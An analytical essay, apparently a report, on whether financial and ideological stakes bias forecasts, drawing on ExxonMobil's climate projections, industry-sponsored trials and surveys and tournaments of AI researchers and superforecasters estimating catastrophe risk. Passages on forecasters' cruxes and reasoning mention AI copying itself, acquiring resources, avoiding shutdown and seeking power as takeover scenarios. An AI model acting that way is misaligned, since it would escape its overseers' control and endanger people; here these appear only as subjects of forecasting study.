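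A single survey of the two organisations couldn't distinguish these explanations. They make different predictions about what happens when a person loses the stake, for example by leaving the company and selling their shares:

| Explanation | Private forecast while the person has the stake | Private forecast after the person loses it |
|---|---|---|
| The interest changed a sincere belief | Same as the public one | Moves away from what the interest favoured |
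| Public statements differ from private belief | Different from the public one | Stays the same, though public statements may change |
| Selection | Same as the public one | Stays the same |

### What ExxonMobil's scientists predicted

The oil company ExxonMobil made public statements that contradicted its own forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected all the known warming projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five scientific papers, and compared them with the temperatures that followed.

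By the simplest count, ten of the 16 projections (63%) agreed with the observed warming within the margin of error. Of the other six, four predicted too little warming and two predicted too much. The share that agreed was as high as 83% when Supran and colleagues used other methods, such as treating projections from the same graph as one. On average, the scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists did.

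Supran and colleagues also calculated a "skill score", on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming temperatures will not change. The company's projections averaged 67%, while those the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

In public, however, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change in 2013.

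This evidence shows a contradiction within the company, but not what Raymond or Tillerson privately believed. They may have knowingly misled the public or persuaded themselves that their own scientists were wrong. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so the company did not keep all its projections secret. ExxonMobil has said that people who accuse it of having known are wrong in their conclusions.

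Supran and colleagues have commitments too. Two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil shares. The group also received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has publicly condemned ExxonMobil. These ties are a good reason to check the calculations, which other researchers can do because the graphs and temperature records are public.

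The scientists worked for an oil company that stood to lose from action on climate change, yet their forecasts were about as accurate as anyone's. Dismissing the forecasts because the company paid for them would have been a mistake.

### How sponsorship affects research

Medicine has much larger samples, because researchers usually have to say who paid for a study. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

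The evidence is of moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second. Cochrane could not tell whether sponsors also under-report harms, because only four papers covered the question and their results were very uncertain.

Poor methods do not seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions were less likely to match their own results.

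Selection could explain part of the pattern, because a company may pay for trials only when it has good reason to expect success. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials in which different sponsors tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial, a difference that the drug's quality could not explain. Publication bias, in which unwelcome results are less likely to be published, explained part of it.

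Commercial funding can also bias research against a product. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. All four reviews funded by competing industries reached unfavourable conclusions. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that the direction of the bias depends on what the funder sells.

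### Distortion in a good cause

In *White hat bias*, Cope and Allison (2010) gave that name to the distortion of research for ends people see as righteous. They checked how later papers described two studies that had found mixed evidence on whether drinking fewer sugary drinks helps people avoid obesity.

*Do Scientists Mislead?*, by the economist Lusk, quotes Cope and Allison's figures. Of the papers citing the first study, 84.3% exaggerated the evidence against sugary drinks, 3.5% understated it and 12.7% described it accurately. Of those citing the second, 66.7% exaggerated the evidence, none understated it and 33% were accurate. Carelessness alone should have produced errors in both directions, so these figures are good evidence of bias, but weaker evidence of its cause. Cope and Allison only conjecture that righteous zeal or anger at industry was responsible, and writers may also exaggerate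 because a clear finding is more interesting than a mixed one.

Cope and Allison disclosed funding from food and drinks companies. The drinks industry's trade body, the American Beverage Association, publicised their paper. Their counts may still be right, but the industry clearly found the idea of white hat bias useful.

A good cause can also make people too hopeful. Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* describes an analysis of 437 articles citing a trial of remdesivir, a drug for COVID-19, in which 55.8% of the articles mentioned only the drug's benefits and 6.4% only its harms. Researchers badly wanted a treatment during the pandemic, although ordinary optimism may also have played a part. An AI booster who believes AI will cure cancer therefore has a righteous motive for distortion, and so does a risk advocate who hopes to prevent extinction.

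The early dispute over 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, shows how hard it is to separate conviction from selection. de Vocht and Albers (2022), in *The population health effects from 5G*, reviewed 15 articles from the first three years of that dispute and looked up the authors' links to industry and to campaign groups:

| Authors' links | Articles | Reported harm for every effect covered | Mixed | Reported no harm |
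|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign groups | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Industry | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

None of the eight articles linked to campaigners assessed the quality of the studies they cited, whereas both industry-linked articles and three of the five independent ones did. This difference is a better sign of bias than the articles' conclusions alone, because people who already believe 5G is harmful are more likely to campaign against it.

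Weller and McCredden reach the opposite verdict on the same dispute in *Understanding the public voices and researchers speaking into the 5G narrative*. They describe the scientists who warn of harm as experienced and independent, and say that those who deny it mostly have links to industry and regulators. De Vocht and Albers replied in 2024 that Weller and McCredden had misunderstood the original review, which classified articles by the authors' links and not by their conclusions. Each pair accuses the other side of having an interest, but neither accusation can settle whether 5G is harmful.

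### Why the evidence on advocates is thinner

Researchers have studied bias among advocates far less than bias among companies. This could mean that advocates are less biased, but it may only reflect what researchers have looked at. A drug trial normally names its sponsor, so anyone can compare results by sponsor. Few researchers declare their moral convictions or their membership of campaign groups, and de Vocht and Albers had to find many of these links by searching the internet. Public health researchers may also be more willing to investigate a soft drinks company than their own colleagues.

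*The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who review health research, argues that critics greatly overstate white hat bias and that industry has used the charge to discredit experts. The guide cites *Source of bias in sugar-sweetened beverage research* (2018), which set out to compare white hat bias with industry bias in 133 articles. About 82% of independent studies concluded that sugary drinks were harmful, compared with 7% of those with industry links.

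The gap is huge, and the industry-linked studies were probably wrong, because a scientific consensus on the harm emerged during the same period. But the comparison cannot measure white hat bias. It grouped all independent researchers together, whether or not they had strong beliefs about sugary drinks, and the consensus itself came largely from independent research. Financial bias may well be the larger problem in nutrition, but that does not show it is also the larger problem in forecasts about AI, where there are no clinical trials to count.

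### Alarms that grow as people repeat them

Public alarm can become biased even if nobody intends it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe two ways this can happen. Some people who know little about a danger reasonably take other people's concern as evidence, and their own concern then becomes evidence for the next person. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. In both cases people hear about the danger more often, and a danger that comes easily to mind seems more likely.

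A simple model shows how little evidence can set off the first process. Each person privately receives a clue about whether a product is dangerous, and each clue is right two times out of three. People announce their verdicts in turn, and everyone hears them. If the first two people say "dangerous", the third should agree even with a clue that says "safe", because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand people may agree based on two clues. If the product is safe, there is a one in nine chance that the first two people are both wrong. The same process can also convince a thousand people that a dangerous product is safe.

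Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around an old chemical dump. In 1978 local newspapers reported that residents feared for their health. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised protests and brought the story to national television. Officials who doubted the danger were accused of a cover-up, and several alarming studies made headlines before other scientists discredited them. The government moved hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to clean up toxic waste sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein say nobody has proved the contamination posed a significant risk to anyone.

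Later research is less reassuring than their account. In *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008) traced 6,181 former residents and found no difference in their overall death rate, though they describe the site as seriously contaminated. In *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009) found more bladder and kidney cancer than expected, but so few cases that chance could explain the excess. The evidence is still incomplete, as the title of Clapp's (2009) editorial, *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, suggests. The worst fears seem to have been exaggerated, but small or slow effects remain possible.

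Kuran and Sunstein argue that such cascades can do good by drawing attention to real problems that people have ignored. They also point out that companies start cascades, for example by publicising a few enormous court awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, writing as pmarca in *Availability Cascades*, adds that neither the size of a cascade nor the absence of one shows whether a topic is important. This applies to investors' excitement about AI as well as to fear of it.

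### What each side in the AI debate stands to gain

AI companies have enormous sums of money at stake. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A year later, its rival Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. On his reading, the core of its business plan is to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company with such commitments has a strong incentive to believe that self-improving AI is both possible and controllable.

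AI companies and investors also fund political groups on different sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

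Organisations that warn about AI handle much smaller sums, but an employee's beliefs probably depend more on their own salary and friends than on the organisation's budget. Many of these organisations rely on a few wealthy donors who are worried about AI, so a researcher who concluded that the danger was small might find it harder to get funding. Some have also staked their reputations on predictions of disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it would be hard for them to change their minds quietly. In a close community, someone who expresses doubts may also lose friends as well as colleagues.

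The interests of donors and companies also overlap. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to organisations that study AI risk, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It disclosed at the time that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, lived with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

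Capability sceptics can also benefit from their forecasts. Gary Marcus has built a large readership by criticising the methods behind today's AI, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published the book *The AI Con* in 2025. A sceptic with such an audience would have something to lose by announcing that AI had turned out as powerful as its makers said. Yann LeCun, who has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta to start a company developing an alternative.

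| Group | What its members may gain | Forecast this favours |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investment, sales, valuable shares | AI will be very powerful, and we can control it |
| Risk organisations | Donations, careers, influence | AI will be very powerful, and it will be hard to control |
| Capability sceptics | Readers, academic standing, sometimes a rival product | AI is overrated |

AI companies and risk organisations have opposite interests in whether people think AI can be controlled, but both benefit if people expect it to be powerful. Their agreement about future capabilities is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their interests conflicted on that question. Selection weakens it further, because people who think AI is overrated are unlikely to apply for jobs at either.

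Many risk advocates also have reason to hope that they are wrong about the danger, because they are enthusiastic about technology and would like AI to cure diseases, including their own.

### Whether company leaders and employees follow the money

Leaders of AI companies don't always make the forecasts that seem most profitable. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, even though they would seem to gain more by calling their products safe. Critics call such warnings marketing, because a technology that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth investing in. Strict rules against catastrophe may also be harder on small competitors than on large companies.

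A company's warning about its own product is weaker evidence of danger if warnings are good for business. Suppose a company would call its product safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous, and would otherwise issue a warning. A reassurance would then be only 1.1 times as likely if the product were safe than if it were dangerous, but a warning would be 10 times as likely if it were dangerous. If warnings were also good for business, the company might issue them 50% of the time for a safe product and 60% for a dangerous one, so a warning would be only 1.2 times as likely if the product were dangerous.

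Some warnings predate the business they supposedly promote. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He could not have been marketing an existing product, although the warning may later have helped OpenAI attract staff and donors.

Anthropic's share filing is harder to interpret. American investors can sue over serious risks that a company fails to disclose, so lawyers have good reason to list every one they can think of. The filing says that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Its section on risks is 90 pages long, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's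 IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose technology is not expected to end humanity, used 50,400.

Mowshowitz, who is worried about AI catastrophe, thinks the filing plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling AI as a mostly routine problem, and makes Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, the company warns investors more mildly than it warns the public, which would suggest that it adjusts its statements to its audience. But this is one critic's reading, and share filings tend to make everything sound routine.

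Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what a company believes than its words. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible critical cybersecurity risks, although it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But about two weeks later OpenAI said it would soon release the model widely, with the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A delay this short is a small sacrifice and may even advertise the model's power.

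Anthropic suffered a clearer loss earlier in the year, when the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours later. The refusal suggests that Anthropic's concerns were at least partly sincere, though they were about how people would use AI, not about extinction. The episode also shows how competition can reward a company that is willing to do what another refuses.

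Employees present another problem for the simple account that money determines beliefs. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. Most employees own shares or hope to, so a halt would probably cost them money. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so on the simple account they should be the least concerned.

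These reports are good evidence against the claim that employees' beliefs simply follow their financial interests, but they are not conclusive. The sources were not a random sample, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. Believing that the models are frighteningly powerful also supports a high share price, although believing that nobody can release them does not. And Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, so the company has attracted worried people from the start.

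### What would show that an interest changed a forecast

The main weakness of an argument from motive is that it can explain opposite claims. AI companies may play down danger to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to seem powerful, and risk advocates may exaggerate danger to attract donors or play it down to keep friends in the industry. Because a motive can be found for any statement, finding one doesn't explain why a group made that particular statement. The same argument could apply equally well to nuclear war or climate change.

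A forecast can be accurate even when the forecaster has a proven motive to slant it, as ExxonMobil's projections show, so someone still has to check the claims. Knowing the motive is most useful for deciding where to look for problems, such as unpublished results or conclusions that go further than the data. It is also a good reason to give less weight to a forecast that readers must take on trust.

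Better evidence would come from following the same people as their stakes change. Researchers could ask AI engineers for confidential forecasts before they join a company, after they receive shares and after they leave, and compare these with forecasts from similar engineers who stayed elsewhere. They could do the same with people who join a risk organisation or lose its funding. Forecasts that changed with people's stakes would suggest that the stakes influence them, while a gap between the groups on the first day would suggest selection, meaning that people who joined already held different views.

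Departures alone are a poor test of whether working at a company shapes people's beliefs, because people often leave after they have changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI methods, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about dangers that already worried him. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Such cases show that people may speak differently once they have left, but they don't show that leaving changed their beliefs.

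Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them, and Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. While the agreements were in force, silence from former employees was very weak evidence that they thought OpenAI was safe.

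Changes that people do not choose would provide a stronger test. If a donor used a lottery to fund half of a group of equally good applicants, researchers could compare the winners' later forecasts with the losers'. Oostrom's study of drug trials suggests another approach, in which developers, their competitors and independent testers evaluate the same AI model and other researchers compare the results. Oostrom also found that registering drug trials in advance may reduce the sponsor's advantage. Companies and campaign groups could similarly publish dated probabilities for specific events, which would make it harder to report only the forecasts that came true.

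## Surveys and tournaments on whether AI will turn out well

Companies and campaign groups have a stake in their forecasts, so researchers have also questioned large numbers of AI specialists and practised forecasters. These surveys and tournaments show how widely informed people disagree, though they can't settle who is right about the long run. Some also include experiments on whether a question's wording affects the answers.

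### What AI researchers expect

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of the 18,459 people they reached, 2,778 (15%) took part.

Survey participants assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median researcher gave a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

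Many researchers took both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. Of the 68% who leaned towards good outcomes, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of those who leaned towards bad outcomes, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. A researcher who puts 70% on good outcomes and 10% on extinction could be counted as either a booster or a risk advocate, so the public quarrel between the two camps makes opinion in the field look more divided than it is.

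Researchers also disagreed about what to do. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% chose faster progress, 35% slower progress, and 27% the current speed. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority.

The survey's response rate was 15%, so the people who did not reply could in principle overturn any of these results. For example, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Among everyone invited, that share could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the nonrespondents agreed, to about 91%, if all of them did.

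Researchers worried about AI might be more likely to answer a survey about it, so Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this bias and then checked for it. Their invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 10% of participants said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a strong prior interest cannot have made up most of the sample. The team also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but this probably matters little, because industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extremely bad outcomes, 5%.

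Some doubt remains because the emails named the organisers and linked to their earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed that some questions would be about risk. One of the funders, Open Philanthropy, also funds work on the dangers of AI. Participants who had thought a lot about extinction from AI gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Some of the first group may have thought about it a lot because they were already worried.

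### How the wording changed the answers

Randomly chosen groups answered different versions of the same question, which is the survey's most useful feature for judging bias. The table shows how long it will be, according to the averaged forecasts, until there is a 50% chance that machines outperform people.

| Version of the question | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Every task, both answer formats combined | 24 (the year 2047) |
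| Every task, with participants naming the year for a given probability | 17 |
| Every task, with participants naming the probability for a given year | 34 |
| Every occupation | 93 (the year 2116) |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. These researchers expected machines to reach that point in 2047, so they should have expected full automation of occupations by then too. Instead they placed it 69 years later, in 2116. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it was not peculiar to one sample.

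Grace and colleagues don't know why answers about tasks and occupations differed. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular surgeon at work may make automation seem harder than thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

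The answer format also made a large difference. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years closer, and many people read this as a sign that ChatGPT had changed researchers' minds. The change was real, because it appeared within the same format, but it was smaller than the 17-year gap between the two formats.

Questions about extinction were less sensitive to wording:

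| What participants estimated | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 51% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, as one of five outcomes adding to 100% | 38% |

The medians for the three direct questions were all 5% or 10%, but the answers were not quite consistent. More people gave at least a 10% chance to a disaster caused by loss of control than to any disaster caused by AI, even though the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more likely. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the figure in the last row is too low for chance to explain. It should if anything have been the highest, because "extremely bad" covers extinction and other disasters, and participants were told to assume that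 the powerful machines would exist. Having to share 100% among five outcomes may have reminded people of all the other ways things could go.

All four versions asked for percentages, which may have affected the answers more than any of the wordings did. In a survey of college graduates connected with the 2022 tournament described below, people who first saw examples of very unlikely events expressed as odds gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower than people who did not. Specialists are more used to small probabilities and should be less easily swayed, but nobody has tested the effect of these examples on them. If the examples lowered their estimates by even a factor of ten, the researchers' median would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

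Gaps of this kind show that something is wrong with the answers, but not in which direction they are biased. A booster who quotes 2047 and a capability sceptic who quotes 2116 are both reporting the survey correctly. If machines can do everything by 2040, both dates were too late. If it happens in 2080, the first was too early and the second too late, and if it happens in 2150, both were too early. Surveying more researchers would not help, because averaging does not remove a shift that the wording causes in everyone's answers.

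### The tournament of 2022

The researchers in that survey typically spent about 16 minutes on it, and earned nothing extra for a careful answer. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave its 169 experts and superforecasters months to argue and money for doing it well. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, explains the four stages in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

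1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that both kinds worked together, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and made its final revisions.

Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and produced more than five million words. The most persuasive explanations won prizes. For dates after 2030, rewards depended on how well participants predicted each other's forecasts.

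Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

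The two groups disagreed much less about what AI would be able to do than about its consequences. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected it by 2060. Experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters put the chance at 2% to 3%. The group that thought AI more dangerous therefore also thought it more likely to produce an economic boom, as one would expect if both forecasts depend on how powerful AI becomes in practice. Under the affect heuristic, people who fear a technology would instead doubt its benefits.

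In the team discussions, the less worried participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from hunting them down. They also expected regulators to keep AI out of critical systems. The more worried participants replied that an AI might use up resources people need without setting out to kill anyone, that companies would hand it control because doing so is efficient, and that it might need to succeed only once. The argument about remote survivors hardly applies to the death of a tenth of humanity, which may partly explain why the experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters' for extinction but less than six times for that lesser catastrophe.

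After four months, neither group had changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they had little fear of embarrassment over forecasts for 2100. Participants who later commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to slow replies, hasty notes and large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, and one wished for calls in which people could examine their assumptions.

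A survey after the tournament gives weak evidence that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk from AI depended on when they expected powerful AI. Those who answered had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of human extinction at 1%. But the later question did not say that AI had to be the cause, and superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so some or all of the increase may come from the change of question.

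The groups gave different probabilities but largely agreed about priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between efforts to prevent various global disasters, both gave AI the largest share.

### Worried experts and cautious superforecasters

The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their fields. The organisers advertised it in a post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members have long treated AI as a major danger. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

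Selection probably raised the experts' estimates, but it can't easily explain the whole gap between them and the superforecasters. Grace and colleagues recruited AI researchers from publication lists, and the median estimates of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power were 5% to 10% across three questions. These figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, because they cover a broader outcome and two of the questions had no deadline. Still, they are no evidence that ordinary AI researchers worry as little as superforecasters do.

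The answers on natural disasters such as asteroid strikes are evidence against another possible explanation, that experts handle small probabilities badly and exaggerate them all. Karger had half expected this explanation to be right. But the experts and the superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural disasters by 2100 at about 0.004%. Scientists have a long record from which to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and the two groups disagreed about risks that lack such a record.

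Without one, superforecasters tend to start from how rarely dramatic change has happened before. This habit served them well on the questions that earned them their title, such as who would win an election or what gold would cost within a year or two, because the safe answer to many such questions is that little will change. Choosing people for success on these questions may also select for those who underrate the chance of a true break with the past. So both groups in the tournament were selected in ways that probably biased them in opposite directions.

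Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other participants' forecasts, and the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.088%. Hadshar points out that their advantage came from predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another, which would make the scores a weaker reason to trust them more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the short-range questions that had settled by mid-2025.

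Karger also warns against treating the two medians as the ends of a range, because the true risk could be higher than the experts' figure or lower than the superforecasters'.

### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. It picked 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

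At the start, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% in the sceptical group. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

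The sceptics were sceptical about catastrophe in this century, not about the technology. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups parted over what would follow:

| Question | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI replace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2045 | 2450 |
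| How likely is AI to cause a severe disaster within 1,000 years? | 40% | 30% |

The disasters in the last row include extinction, a huge fall in population and a collapse in human wellbeing. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The concerned group expected that AI far beyond human ability would arrive soon and develop dangerous goals fairly often, and that society would respond poorly. The sceptics expected slower change with more chances to correct mistakes, and thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. Neither group fits the definition of AI boosters. Comparing boosters with risk advocates would require people who expect AI to transform the world soon and safely, and neither project set out to recruit them.

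The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

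Those numbers also determine what the sceptics' estimate should be if it doesn't happen. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 1% chance of moving from 0.1% to 1%, there must be a 99% chance of moving to about 0.09%, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is roughly 0.1%. The sceptics therefore expected to reach 2030 with their opinion almost unchanged. Even the result they would find most alarming would leave them at a twentieth of the concerned group's figure.

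The institute calculated that, for a typical pair of participants, the answer to the best question would close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. Better questions may exist, but there is a limit to how much they can be expected to narrow the gap, because if a single event in the next few years would settle the disagreement, and both groups knew how likely it was, they would already disagree less.

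The two groups would also change their views in response to different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about whether researchers were succeeding at making AI follow human intentions. One was about war between major powers, which might set off a race to build more powerful systems. The sceptics were looking for evidence of AI helping to create lethal technologies or seeking power in a harmful way. AI's near-term economic effects and many of its widely reported abilities would have changed few minds in either group.

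### Whether worldview or bias explains the gap

Unbiased people can stay far apart even after eighty hours of discussion, so a lasting disagreement does not prove that either side is stubborn. Suppose both groups agree that a piece of evidence is ten times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, someone at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and someone at 25% should move to about 77%. The gap between them would grow from about 25 percentage points to about 76, even though both responded correctly to the same evidence.

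The source of each group's starting point therefore matters. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Further facts about AI do not determine which of these base rates is right.

The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought had a poor record. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested testing whether this is a bias by checking if the concerned participants trust long arguments on every subject or only about AI. If they trust them on every subject, they have a general method, which may be right or wrong, but if they trust them only about AI, they are making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader replied that the contrast may come from the subject, because someone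 who predicts that the future will differ from the past has to explain why, step by step, while someone who predicts more of the same can just point to the past.

In the larger tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war too. A general sense that the world is fragile or robust would produce this pattern, but attachment to one idea about AI would not. Such an outlook can still be a bias, because a person may overrate or underrate every danger out of temperament.

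Loyalty also seems to have played a part. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following respected colleagues is sensible if they reach their views separately, but it can keep a whole group from changing its view if everyone waits for the others to move first. Karger and colleagues found that the participants in the 2022 tournament who were most convinced of the danger from AI expected other people's long-range estimates to be higher than they were.

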